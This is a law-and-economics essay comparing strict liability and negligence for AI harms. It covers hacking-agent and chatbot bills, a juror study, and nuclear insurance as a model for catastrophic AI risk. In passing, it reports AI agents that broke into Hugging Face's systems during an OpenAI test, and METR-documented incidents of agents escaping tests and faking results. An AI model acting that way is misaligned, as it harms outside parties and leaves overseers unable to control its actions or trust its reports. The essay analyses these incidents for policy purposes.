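OpenAI's technical report would help anyone who wanted to sue the company. Ramakrishnan argues that liability of any kind can discourage developers from looking for dangers and telling others about them. Records of an investigation may help victims prove that a model caused their loss. They may also show that the developer knew of the danger, which can lead a court to award punitive damages on top of compensation.

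Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would solve this problem only in part and might make matters worse. The developer would pay whether or not it knew, but evidence of bad conduct would still tend to increase awards. Evidence that the model caused the harm would become more damaging, since the victim would need to prove little else.

To separate these effects, suppose a model creates $30 million of expected harm. An investigation costing $1 million would reveal a flaw that the developer could fix for $2 million, and the repair would prevent $10 million of the harm. The investigation is worthwhile because it saves $10 million for a total of $3 million. The table shows what the developer expects to pay, excluding punitive damages.

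| Rule and evidence | Without the investigation | With the investigation and repair | Does the developer investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability; victims can always trace the harm | $30 million | $23 million | Yes |
| Strict liability; victims can trace half the harm in either case | $15 million | $13 million | Yes |
| Strict liability; the investigation's records raise the traceable share from 50 to 90 per cent | $15 million | $21 million | No |
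| Negligence; no court would blame the developer for not investigating | $0 | $3 million | No |

The objection therefore applies more broadly to negligence than to strict liability. Strict liability gives a developer a reason to investigate as long as victims can trace the harm without the developer's help. Under negligence, a developer may prefer not to know about the flaw even when victims can trace the harm themselves, because a court may require the developer to fix a flaw it has found.

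A court applying negligence could change the result in the last row by treating the failure to investigate as careless. If victims could trace all the harm, a developer that did not investigate would face up to $30 million in damages, so it would spend the $3 million. Ramakrishnan gives a similar example about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Victims of a cyberattack will struggle to show which model the attacker downloaded, whereas a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can record how people use it. Strict liability and negligence therefore both reward the developer for releasing open weights, the riskier option, but a court applying negligence may find that choice unreasonable.

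Negligence works for open release because the decision is public and a court can easily see it. It gives less protection against poor investigation of a model, because a court will find it much harder to judge how deeply a developer investigated.

Ramakrishnan mentions another advantage of negligence. Victims have to find out what the company did, and their lawyers may uncover dangerous practices that regulators and the public then learn about. Under strict liability, the lawyers have less reason to look. He does not think this justifies making injured people bear the extra burden of proof.

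Neither rule gives a developer much financial reason to publish findings that would help its rivals. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or neutral experts need the power to check whether developers are investigating properly. Even if courts applied strict liability to the harm, such a regulator would have to set a standard for how developers investigate and report incidents.

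### Defining the developer's duties

Some opponents of strict liability would rather put the legal effort into specifying what careful AI development requires. That work is needed, since van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), found it unclear how courts would define a frontier developer's duty of care or decide whether a company had breached it. In one of their hypothetical cases, which resembles the events of July 2026, a company loses control of a test of a model's abilities and the damage spreads to other people's computers. They thought the company might be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions. They also noted that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, so a campaign for strict liability could take years and fail.

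Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. Courts would let victims claim for some financial and emotional injuries when a model behaves in a way that would be serious wrongdoing in a person. They would also adopt a malfunction doctrine, under which the victim of a model that did something closely resembling a crime could put the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. A judge might go further and make the developer prove that it took care.

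A malfunction doctrine would have helped Hugging Face, because it would plainly be a crime for a person to break into a company's systems as the agents did. The doctrine would also encourage some hidden precautions, because a developer that expected to have to prove its care would have reason to test thoroughly and keep good records.

But the jury would still have to decide how much testing was enough. Developers might spend too much on precautions that look impressive in court and too little on ones that are hard to document, such as giving a worried engineer time to follow up a suspicion. A developer that proved it was careful would still have no reason to run fewer agents. If the doctrine were so demanding that developers almost always lost, it would amount to strict liability for malfunctions. Ramakrishnan says he is open to a narrow rule of that kind.

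Legislators can choose more than one liability rule for AI. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that different uses of AI and different kinds of harm call for different rules, including negligence in some settings and strict liability in others. The attack on Hugging Face, in which a developer's own test injured a stranger, is among the stronger candidates for strict liability, while a reasonable but mistaken diagnosis is among the weaker ones.

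### When the developer does not know what works

Shavell's result assumes that injurers know which precautions work, but AI developers often don't. OpenAI took nearly a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If a developer thinks the expected harm is a tenth of its true size, strict liability will affect its decisions about as much as if courts awarded only a tenth of the proper damages.

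Strict liability could still improve matters in two ways. First, a developer that has to pay for harm has reason to treat research into its causes as a precaution worth paying for. Second, the developer has reason to run fewer agents or delay a release, which reduces the danger from failures that nobody understands, even when it doesn't know which safeguard would work. Negligence gives a developer much less reason to do either, unless a court is willing to rule on how much research the developer should have done or how many agents it should have run.

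A developer that badly underestimates the danger will not judge either response well. Van der Merwe and his co-authors worried that irrational developers would go ahead despite the risk of liability. Weil would require developers to buy insurance, so that the insurer, a more cautious company, would also have to estimate the risk.

For strict liability to improve its precautions, a developer, like the blasting firm, needs only to know more than a court does, and OpenAI's staff had at least seen their models' behaviour before July. But some of what went wrong was a failure to use guardrails the company already had and warnings it had already received. A court can judge such failures in hindsight, and strict liability would have prevented them only if the prospect of damages had made the company more attentive.

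### Dividing the bill

OpenAI built the model, ran the test and used the agents, so there is little doubt that it should answer for the agents' behaviour. Other cases will often involve several companies. For example, a developer may hire a contractor to test its model, another company may modify the model and offer it to customers, and one of those customers may use it to attack someone.

Ramakrishnan thinks it would be absurd to hold the original developer strictly liable in all these cases. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into databases and steals from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. He also imagines a university that carelessly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases. In each case, someone other than the developer was in a better position to prevent the harm, and making the developer pay could lead it to restrict a valuable product.

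The Future of Life Institute's bill would make all the frontier developers involved in producing a model jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. The developers would then divide the damages according to how much each contributed to the harm. The bill exempts users and companies that only deploy the model, though other laws, such as negligence, would still apply to them. Porcaro instead suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable.

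Under joint liability, the victim does not have to find out which company was to blame. But the companies still have the same problem as the two firms blasting in one valley. If each company pays a fixed share of the damages, it has less reason to take care, and a court can adjust the shares only by examining the companies' precautions.

A developer and its testing contractor can deal with part of this problem by contract. The developer might agree to pay for accidents if the contractor lets it inspect the test environment, or the contractor might accept the risk for a higher fee. The Institute's bill would cancel contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability. This would protect small companies with little bargaining power, but it could prevent a developer from shifting the cost to a large contractor that controls the test.

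Victims can affect the risk too. Hugging Face, a technology company, can do much more to protect itself than the neighbours of a blasting site can. If it could recover every loss from OpenAI, it would have somewhat less reason to spend money on security, though the threat of human hackers would still give it plenty of reason. A defence of contributory negligence would restore the incentive, but it would require a court to examine the victim's conduct, which here means Hugging Face's security.

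Under negligence, the victim must prove that the developer was careless, that its model caused the loss, and that the carelessness itself caused the loss. Weil argues that the last of these will often be impossible to prove. If a developer skipped some tests, nobody may be able to say whether they would have revealed the fault. Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove that carelessness caused the loss.

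Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when it would defeat many deserving claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Guido Calabresi, by then a judge, held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan also suspects that judges accept weaker evidence of causation when they have seen strong evidence of carelessness, so some victims might find it harder to win if strict liability removed that evidence from the trial. He calls this speculative, but it is a reason to doubt that courts would ignore conduct completely under strict liability.

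### The Senate proposals

The attack prompted a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Josh Hawley, the Republican chair, compared AI developers to manufacturers that must pay when a faulty product hurts someone. Chris Painter, METR's president, asked for more public information about incidents and about how well safeguards work. He warned that agents now do so much, so quickly, that people often can't supervise them in detail.

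Hawley disagrees with much of his party. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI, and the White House prefers voluntary commitments by the companies. But *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande 2026) describes bipartisan support at the hearing for civil and criminal liability, both for the companies that make advanced models and for the people who use them.

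Hawley summed up his approach as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, but the bill he announced with the Democrat Chris Murphy is closer to negligence than to strict liability. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that, under the AI Agent Accountability Act, someone who knowingly runs an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused damage by hacking. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

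A court would therefore have to decide which safeguards were reasonable. For the attack on Hugging Face, it could consider the unused guardrails and the missed warnings, but it would have the usual trouble judging the quality of the isolation and the depth of the testing. A developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing under the bill for harm that still occurred, however many agents it ran.

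The words "had reason to know" would make deliberate ignorance less attractive, because a developer could not escape liability by refusing to test its agents for hacking ability. They would not remove the problem entirely, because a developer that never tested could still argue in court about what it should have known, while one that tested and found the ability would certainly have known about it.

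## Chatbot injuries: which proposed laws drop the test of conduct

A bill before New Jersey's legislature would make the provider of an AI chatbot pay for a user's injury even if the provider had taken "all reasonable care". Assembly Bill A5607 was introduced on 5 October 2026 and was still with the Appropriations Committee on 17 November, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026), which names three Assembly members as sponsors. Neither house has passed the bill.

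Hugging Face was a stranger to OpenAI's test, as a pedestrian is to a driver, but a chatbot's user has chosen the product and may be paying for it. This changes the economic analysis of liability, because a customer who knows about a danger can refuse to buy.

### New Jersey's A5607

The bill follows a model that three advocacy groups published in January 2026. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), in *People-First Chatbot Bill*, compare a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails to open. They argue that technology companies have released chatbots with little oversight or transparency. One of the three groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), supports A5607 as a way for people harmed by chatbots to hold companies accountable in court. The supporters mostly talk about accountability rather than precautions that courts cannot observe, though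 their complaint about transparency is close to that argument.

The journalist Al Landes, in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*, quotes the lawyer Scott Christie, who expects lawsuits to cost providers hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars each. Christie points to the combination of strict liability and damages of $5,000 per violation, which plaintiffs could collect without proving harm.

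According to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, users could claim the $5,000 minimum when a provider breaks the bill's privacy and operational rules, such as the ban on using people's chats to choose advertisements. This penalizes conduct, and the minimum is the same however much or little harm the violation caused. The bill's separate injury clause makes the provider pay for harm regardless of its conduct.

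A5607 therefore adds strict liability to a set of conduct standards. Providers would have to assess their chatbots for risks every month and reduce the risks they found, partly under rules written by the state's Attorney General. An Illinois bill, the *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), has the injury clause but no conduct standards. It would let an injured user sue for actual damages and legal costs however careful the provider had been.

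### What counts as an injury from a chatbot

Suppose a user cuts a finger while chopping onions for a chatbot's recipe. The recipe was correct, but without it the user would have ordered a pizza. The chatbot also made such an accident more likely, because people who cook more cut themselves more often. Read literally, a clause that covers any injury from the use of a chatbot might include this cut.

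Product liability law normally avoids this result by requiring a defect. A sharp knife is not defective merely because it cuts its owner. Under New Jersey's current Products Liability Act, the claimant must show a manufacturing defect, a design defect or inadequate warnings. The maker can defend its design by showing that no practical and technically feasible alternative existed.

National Law Review points out that A5607 does not expressly settle whether users would have to prove a defect or whether existing defences would survive. The model bill's injury clause doesn't mention defects, but a separate clause classes chatbots as products for product liability actions, and another preserves every defence "available at law". If judges read a defect requirement into A5607, it will mainly stop providers from arguing that a chatbot is a service. If they don't, the bill will impose strict liability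 in the economists' sense, and only the definitions of injury and cause will exclude claims such as one for a cut finger.

Even the smaller change would matter. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against a companion chatbot's developer to proceed in May 2025, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The decision doesn't bind New Jersey's courts, and no higher court reviewed it because the parties settled in January 2026. A provider could still challenge A5607 under the First Amendment.

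The bill also applies far down the supply chain. It defines a provider as anyone who "creates, distributes, or otherwise makes available a chatbot", which could include a shop with a customer service assistant on its website. The shop probably knows less about the model's dangers than a court could find out. Strict liability can improve the shop's precautions only indirectly, by giving it a reason to choose a safer model or to demand that the developer cover its losses.

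### Laws that keep the test

Most other legislation on AI injuries, such as the Senate bill on agents that hack, keeps some test of the product or the developer's behaviour. In a study of how mock jurors assign blame for accidents involving AI, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) write that no American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products.

Among laws already adopted, the European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) comes nearest to dropping the test of conduct. It covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person doesn't have to prove negligence but does have to prove a defect, meaning that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Psychological harm counts if it is medically recognised, which matters for chatbots. But the directive's preamble excludes mere information, such as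 the contents of an e-book, so a court may have to decide whether a dangerous answer is a fault in the software or only bad information.

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings, broken warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. A 2026 draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users.

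California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation or argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. The victim still has to prove whatever existing law requires, which is often negligence.

New York has taken the opposite approach to A5607. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* describes a law that lists a dozen features companion chatbots may not use with children. For example, they may not claim to have emotions or encourage secrecy. Holmes expected definite rules like this to replace the vague standard of the prudent man, though this one is less definite than the rule of the road. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection group, asks where ordinary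 responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

| Text | Status in November 2026 | What makes the company liable | What a court must judge about the product or the company's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey A5607 | In committee | Use of the chatbot injures a user | Perhaps nothing, unless courts require a defect |
| New Jersey Products Liability Act | In force | A defect causes harm | Whether the product was reasonably safe, and whether a feasible alternative design existed |
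| EU directive 2024/2853 | Applies to products marketed after 9 December | A defect causes harm | How much safety people are entitled to expect |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in 2025 | A defective design, missing warning, broken warranty or unreasonable danger causes harm | Whether the design and warnings were adequate, and how much danger is reasonable |
| Blackburn draft | Draft | A breach of the duty of care causes harm | Which harms were foreseeable, and what the developer should have done about them |
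| California AB 316 | In force | Whatever existing law requires | Whatever existing law requires, except that the AI's autonomy is no defence |
| New York companion chatbot law | In force from January 2027 | The chatbot uses a prohibited feature with a child | Whether its behaviour fits one of the listed definitions |

### How a defect test becomes a test of care

Courts ignore the maker's care in some product cases. If one airbag in a million leaves the factory with a loose wire, the maker is liable for that airbag even if its inspections were excellent. The court only has to compare the airbag with the maker's own plans.

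A harmful conversation rarely fits the pattern of a manufacturing defect, in which one copy of a product departs from its intended design. Every user gets the same model, so no copy has a flaw that the others lack. The developer also has no specification of each correct answer to compare with the harmful one. The user will therefore usually have to challenge the design of the whole product and show what a better design would have been.

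Suppose a provider could add a filter that detects talk of suicide and directs the user to a crisis line. The filter costs $2 million a year, including the nuisance of interrupting conversations about novels and history, and prevents $5 million of expected harm. A court decides whether the chatbot is defective without the filter by comparing $2 million with $5 million. This is the Hand formula, applied to an alternative design instead of the barge owner's missing attendant, and the court needs the same information about costs, probabilities and alternatives.

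Now suppose the provider could also spend $1 million a year testing how the model behaves in conversations that last for weeks, and could use the results to prevent $3 million of harm. An injured user can point to the filter as a safer design, especially if a rival already has one. But the user can hardly describe the safer design that the tests would have produced, because nobody has run them. So the provider will install the filter and skip the tests, just as the blasting firm built the barrier but left its crew untrained.

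To decide whether a harm was foreseeable, a court must also judge what a careful developer would have learned, such as whether a user might stop taking medicine after months of conversation with a chatbot. Courts can avoid this by judging the product by what is known at the time of trial. New Jersey's highest court did this in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), holding that asbestos companies could be liable for failing to warn of dangers even if nobody could have known of them at the time. But two years later, in a case about a drug, it allowed the maker to show that the danger had been unknowable.

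The European directive generally lets a manufacturer escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence applies unusually well to the emergent behaviour that worries Weil, because a company may owe nothing for a failure that no existing test would have revealed. The company therefore has less reason to develop a test that would reveal it.

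In other ways, the directive reduces what the victim and the court need to know. A judge can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only need to show that a defect is likely. These rules should encourage some precautions that outsiders cannot see, because a company that lacks good evidence of safety may lose. But the company, like a developer that has to prove its own care, has most reason to take the precautions it can document.

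Unlike A5607's literal wording, a defect requirement also lets a court weigh a chatbot's benefits, so providers have less reason to refuse useful answers, such as those about medicine doses in Ramakrishnan's example.

### What customers know about the danger

Shavell (1980) shows that when the victims are customers, the best rule depends on what they know about the risk. His example is food poisoning in restaurants, but the same reasoning applies to a chatbot subscription.

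Suppose it costs a provider $4 a month to serve one user, or $5 with proper precautions. The expected harm to the user is $6 a month without the precautions and $3 with them. Four people value a month's subscription at $12, $9, $7 and $4. With precautions, each subscription costs society $8, so only the first two people should subscribe. They gain $4 and $1, for a total welfare of $5.

Under strict liability, the provider takes the precautions and competition sets the price at $8, which includes the expected damages. The two people who should subscribe do so, even if they have never thought about the danger.

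Under negligence, a careful provider owes no damages and charges $5. Users who know that they face another $3 of expected harm count the full price as $8, and again only two subscribe. But if users think the expected harm is only $1, the full price seems to be $6, and the person who values the subscription at $7 also subscribes, at a net loss to society of $1. Users who overestimate the risk can miss a product that would have been good for them.

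Without liability, providers take precautions only if users can tell how dangerous each provider's chatbot is. Users who can tell prefer a careful provider, whose subscription costs $5 and comes with $3 of harm, to a careless one, whose subscription costs $4 and comes with $6 of harm. If users know only how dangerous chatbots are on average, no provider can charge more for being safer, so none takes the precautions. The table gives total welfare in each case.

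| What users know | Strict liability | Negligence | No liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each provider's risk | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Only the average risk | $5 | $5 | $2 |
| They think the risk is a third of its true size | $5 | $4 | −$2 |

The figures for negligence assume that a court can see the precautions and require them. If it can't, a provider can meet the legal standard without taking them, and negligence produces the same results as no liability. But users who could compare providers would still protect themselves. Strict liability therefore matters most when neither the court nor the customer can see how careful the provider is.

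Chatbot users today probably can't judge how safe each chatbot is. They can tell that one is ruder than another, but they have little idea how often each one worsens a delusion. The proposal by Winters and colleagues includes a duty to publish key safety figures, which could help users compare providers and so reduce the need for liability. But someone would have to choose the figures, and providers would have little reason to improve anything the figures left out.

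### Lawn mowers and unlimited conversations

The price has less effect on how often people use a product after they have bought it. Shavell gives the example of a power lawn mower. Under strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, the price includes the expected damages, so people buy the right number of mowers. But owners who use their mowers carefully expect compensation for any injury, so they have no financial reason to mow less often.

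Negligence does better here if users know the risk, because they bear their own losses each time they mow. If they misjudge it, no rule in Shavell's model leads to the best outcome, because strict liability removes their reason to limit use and negligence lets them decide how much to mow based on a mistaken view of the risk.

A monthly subscription with unlimited conversations resembles the mower. If each hour of conversation carries ten cents of expected harm, and one more hour is worth four cents to the user, an informed user under negligence will stop. Under strict liability, the same user has a financial reason to continue, since the provider will pay for any injury and the hour costs nothing extra.

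But unlike a mower manufacturer, a chatbot provider can charge by the hour or limit long sessions, because every conversation runs through its own computers. A charge of ten cents an hour would work like the mileage fee for driverless cars. Strict liability would give the provider a reason to restrain use in these ways, while negligence would do so only if a court required it. Landes suggests that strict liability may also lead providers to watch their users more closely. The model bill's limits on profiling would not prevent this, because they do not apply when a provider examines chats for the user's safety. Users might reasonably regard the extra surveillance as another drawback of strict liability.

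### Injuries that money cannot repair, and chatbots that cost nothing

Most people who talk to a chatbot late into the night are not counting on damages if they are harmed. Shavell recognises that his argument about prices holds only for losses that money can compensate. If diners underestimate the risk of dying from food poisoning, strict liability will not stop them from taking more risk than they would want.

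In the subscription example, suppose that $2 of the $3 of expected harm is the risk of death, and that courts award nothing for the loss of life itself. The price under strict liability is then $6 instead of $8. Users who know about the danger add the missing $2 when they decide whether to subscribe. The person who values the subscription at $7 and has never heard of the danger subscribes, but shouldn't, because its full cost, including the risk of death, is $8.

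Larger awards to the families, or a fine, could add the missing $2 to the price. Unaware users would then face the right price, but informed users would count the danger twice, once in the $8 they pay and again in their fear of dying. The informed user who values the subscription at $9 would not buy it, although it is worth more to them than its full cost of $8. So for fatal injuries, unlike broken windows, what users know matters even under strict liability.

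Many chatbots are free, which weakens the argument about prices in another way. Suppose advertising brings in $6 a month per user, and this reflects a real benefit to the advertisers. If precautions cost the same as before, a provider under negligence makes $1 a month on each user and doesn't need to charge. Under strict liability, it loses $2 and has to charge users $2, find other savings or close accounts. The right price would be $2, because that covers the part of the cost that the advertisers don't.

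A provider that wants to grow quickly may persuade its investors to cover the $2 instead. Users then pay nothing, and those who underestimate the danger use the chatbot too much. The provider still has reason to take the precautions, because spending $1 saves it $3 in damages whoever pays for the service. Strict liability can therefore make a free chatbot safer while doing little to reduce its use.

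A5607 might bring back prices in another way, because its restrictions on using chats for advertising would probably reduce what providers earn from free users. If advertising brought in $3 a month instead of $6, a strictly liable provider without investors willing to cover its losses would have to charge $5.

### Jurors who blame the user

Users can also do a lot to prevent chatbot injuries, such as checking medical advice with a doctor or backing up files before letting an AI system reorganise them. The European directive lets courts reduce or refuse damages when the victim was careless, but a court must then decide what a careful user would have done.

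Nguyen and colleagues tested how people make such decisions in an online experiment with 199 Americans. Each participant read two of four stories about accidents involving generative AI. In one, an AI deleted business data, and the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants first divided the fault in percentages among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI. They then learned that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

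Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some of the blame in at least one story. When they had to reassign the AI's share, they gave at least part of it to the victim or the user, rather than all of it to the company, in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. Some of these participants were only scaling up everyone's share in proportion. On a stricter measure that allows for this, blame moved towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent).

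One participant had put 10 per cent of the fault on the victim, 40 on the company, 35 on the user and 15 on the AI. When the AI was left out, the same participant put 25 per cent on the victim and 30 on the company. If the loss was $100,000 and the law reduced damages by the victim's share of fault, the victim would receive $75,000 instead of $90,000, although the facts were the same.

Some of these changes may only show that people give different answers when asked twice, because no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still included. The participants also worked alone from short written stories, while real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. The experiment tested how people allocate fault, not how they decide cases under strict liability, where a jury need not find the company at fault. It does show that a judgment about the victim can be unstable when that judgment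 determines the damages.

The instability matters more under rules that deny all damages to a victim above some level of fault. In many American states, a victim who is half to blame gets nothing. In a story about a friend who followed an AI-generated weight-loss plan despite kidney problems, participants assigned the victim 64 per cent of the fault on average, enough to rule out any payment under such a law.

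Nguyen and colleagues explained rules like this to some participants and let them watch the damages change on a calculator. These participants altered their findings enough to cross a threshold in only 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned only about rules without thresholds. One who did cross lowered the victim's share in the data story from 50 to 49 per cent and gave the same reasons as before. On a loss of $100,000, that change would increase the victim's damages by $51,000.

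Nguyen and colleagues recommend making negligent deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable, which would protect the victim when the user has no money. Joint liability wouldn't help when the blame shifts to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers. In their stories, the user and the victim are different people. Under A5607 the injured person is the user, so any blame that jurors shifted to either role would reduce the same person's damages.

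## Nuclear accidents and AI catastrophes: harms larger than the firm can pay

Suppose an AI developer has assets of $10 billion, and there is a 1 per cent chance that its model causes an accident that does $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $200 million would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. This would reduce the expected harm to society by $500 million, so the developer should take the precaution. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion, however much a court awards, so the precaution reduces the developer's expected loss by only $50 million. It therefore doesn't take the precaution, even under strict liability with a court that measures the harm perfectly.

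Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) models how much care such a firm takes. Let A be the firm's assets, H a harm larger than A, and p(x) the probability of that harm when the firm spends x on care. Under strict liability, the firm chooses x to minimize x + p(x)A, while the socially optimal x minimizes x + p(x)H. The firm therefore takes the same care as it would if courts awarded only a fraction A/H, here a tenth, of the proper damages. The developer would need assets of more than about $40 billion for the precaution to be worth its cost.

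Victims can no longer claim money that a firm has spent on safety, so precautions are slightly cheaper for a firm that might go bankrupt. In this example the discount is only $1 million, because the accident is so unlikely.

### Too many projects and bigger accidents

A judgment-proof developer also takes on too many risky projects. Suppose the project that creates this risk is worth $300 million to the developer, before any spending on safety or damages. The project costs society $700 million with the precaution ($200 million for the precaution and $500 million in expected harm) and $1 billion without it. Both costs exceed $300 million, so the project should not go ahead. But the developer expects to pay only $100 million in damages if it skips the precaution, so it goes ahead, expecting to gain $200 million.

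Once an accident is large enough to take everything the developer has, a larger one costs the developer nothing more. A safeguard that halved the harm to $50 billion would therefore be worth $500 million to society but nothing to the developer. Likewise, the developer would pay nothing extra if running twice as many agents raised the harm to $400 billion.

Shavell found that the effect on care is less severe under negligence. If a court can see the precaution and requires it, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing after an accident, so the precaution saves the developer 1 per cent of its assets. Under strict liability the precaution saves only half of one per cent, because the developer still pays for any accident that happens.

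| Developer's assets | Takes the precaution under strict liability? | Takes the precaution under negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $20 billion | No | No |
| $20 billion to $40 billion | No | Yes |
| More than $40 billion | Yes | Yes |

So for very large harms, strict liability can produce less care than negligence, at least for precautions that a court can observe.

A large enough catastrophe could kill the people who would have claims, or destroy the courts that would hear them. Even a wealthy developer would then pay no damages, so liability gives it no reason to prevent such a catastrophe. Its owners and staff would presumably still want to survive, but that only makes them consider their own lives, and they might accept a risk that everyone else would refuse.

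### Insurance for nuclear accidents

Nuclear power raised this problem long before AI did. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which caps what the American nuclear industry must pay for an accident and ensures that money is available up to the cap. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that the owners of commercial reactors must bear all liability for nuclear damage to the public, so victims don't have to work out whether the owner, the builder or a supplier was to blame. After a severe release of radiation, owners also give up most of their legal defences, which brings the rule close to strict liability.

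The money comes in layers:

- The owner buys $500 million of liability insurance for each site.
- If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor.
- A surcharge can add another 5 per cent to these payments, which brings the total available for one accident to about $16.3 billion.
- Congress decides whether to provide anything beyond that, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

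In August 2026, *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations still set the amounts at $500 million per site and $158,026,000 per reactor. An owner pays at most $24,714,000 per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount per reactor could take more than six years. Owners must show each year that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit or enough spare cash flow. If an owner fails to pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, can pay in its place, take a claim on the owner's property and suspend the owner's licence.

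No American nuclear accident has drawn on the shared layer of coverage. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Liability for a similar accident at an American site would be limited to $47.8 billion, leaving more than $42 billion for Congress to consider. Critics call this limit a subsidy because it protects the industry from the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a secure source of compensation, and perhaps get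 it sooner than through ordinary lawsuits.

The amounts also depend on how the law defines a reactor. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as one reactor when owners share the cost of an accident. A plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would owe nothing toward that shared cost, because each reactor is below the 100-megawatt threshold. Liability for reactors that small is capped at $560 million, and the federal government pays whatever part of that the owner's insurance doesn't cover. None of these rules depends on how much care the owner takes.

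### Operators who inspect one another

Sharing the cost makes payment more certain but weakens the incentive to prevent an accident. If an accident at a plant with one reactor used up the full $16.3 billion, the plant's owner would contribute at most $165.9 million to the shared layer, about 1 per cent of the total. The insurers and the other owners would pay the rest. The owner would also lose a valuable reactor, which is a strong reason to avoid a meltdown, but the size of that loss does not depend on the harm to the neighbours.

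The other owners, however, gain a reason to watch. An accident at any plant could cost each owner up to $165.9 million for each reactor it owns, and would probably make the public and the regulator more hostile to all of them. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experienced staff to inspect plants and grade how well their operators run them. The chief executives see one another's grades. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves, considers the institute's assessments when it sets premiums. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the liability policies, sends its own engineers to plants.

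These inspectors look at training, maintenance and management, the kind of precautions that a court would struggle to judge after a blasting accident. They need standards for how a good operator behaves in order to grade a plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has its own rules, so the industry's safety record is weak evidence of what liability would achieve without anyone setting standards of conduct.

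### What compulsory insurance does to care

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If the developer with $10 billion bought cover for the full $100 billion, nine-tenths of its premium would cover damages that it would not otherwise pay. Many proposals therefore require firms to buy insurance before they can do the activity.

Suppose the law requires the developer to buy full cover, and an insurer can provide it at a premium equal to the expected claims. If the insurer can check whether the developer takes the precaution, it charges $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it. The precaution then saves the developer $500 million, the same as it saves society. The developer would also abandon the project worth $300 million, because even the lower premium is more than the project is worth.

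If the insurer can't check whether the developer has taken a precaution, it charges the same premium either way. The precaution then saves the developer nothing, because the insurer pays for any accident. Before the law required insurance, the developer was at least risking its own $10 billion. Economists call this weakening of the incentive to take care moral hazard, and it is apparently why the Soviet Union banned liability insurance.

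One remedy is to insure only the part of the harm that the firm cannot pay for. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that for AI developers Weil prefers a policy of this kind, which would pay only after an accident had used up all the company's assets. The table shows how much the $200 million precaution would save the developer under each arrangement.

| Insurance | If the insurer can check the precaution | If the insurer cannot check it |
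|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $50 million |
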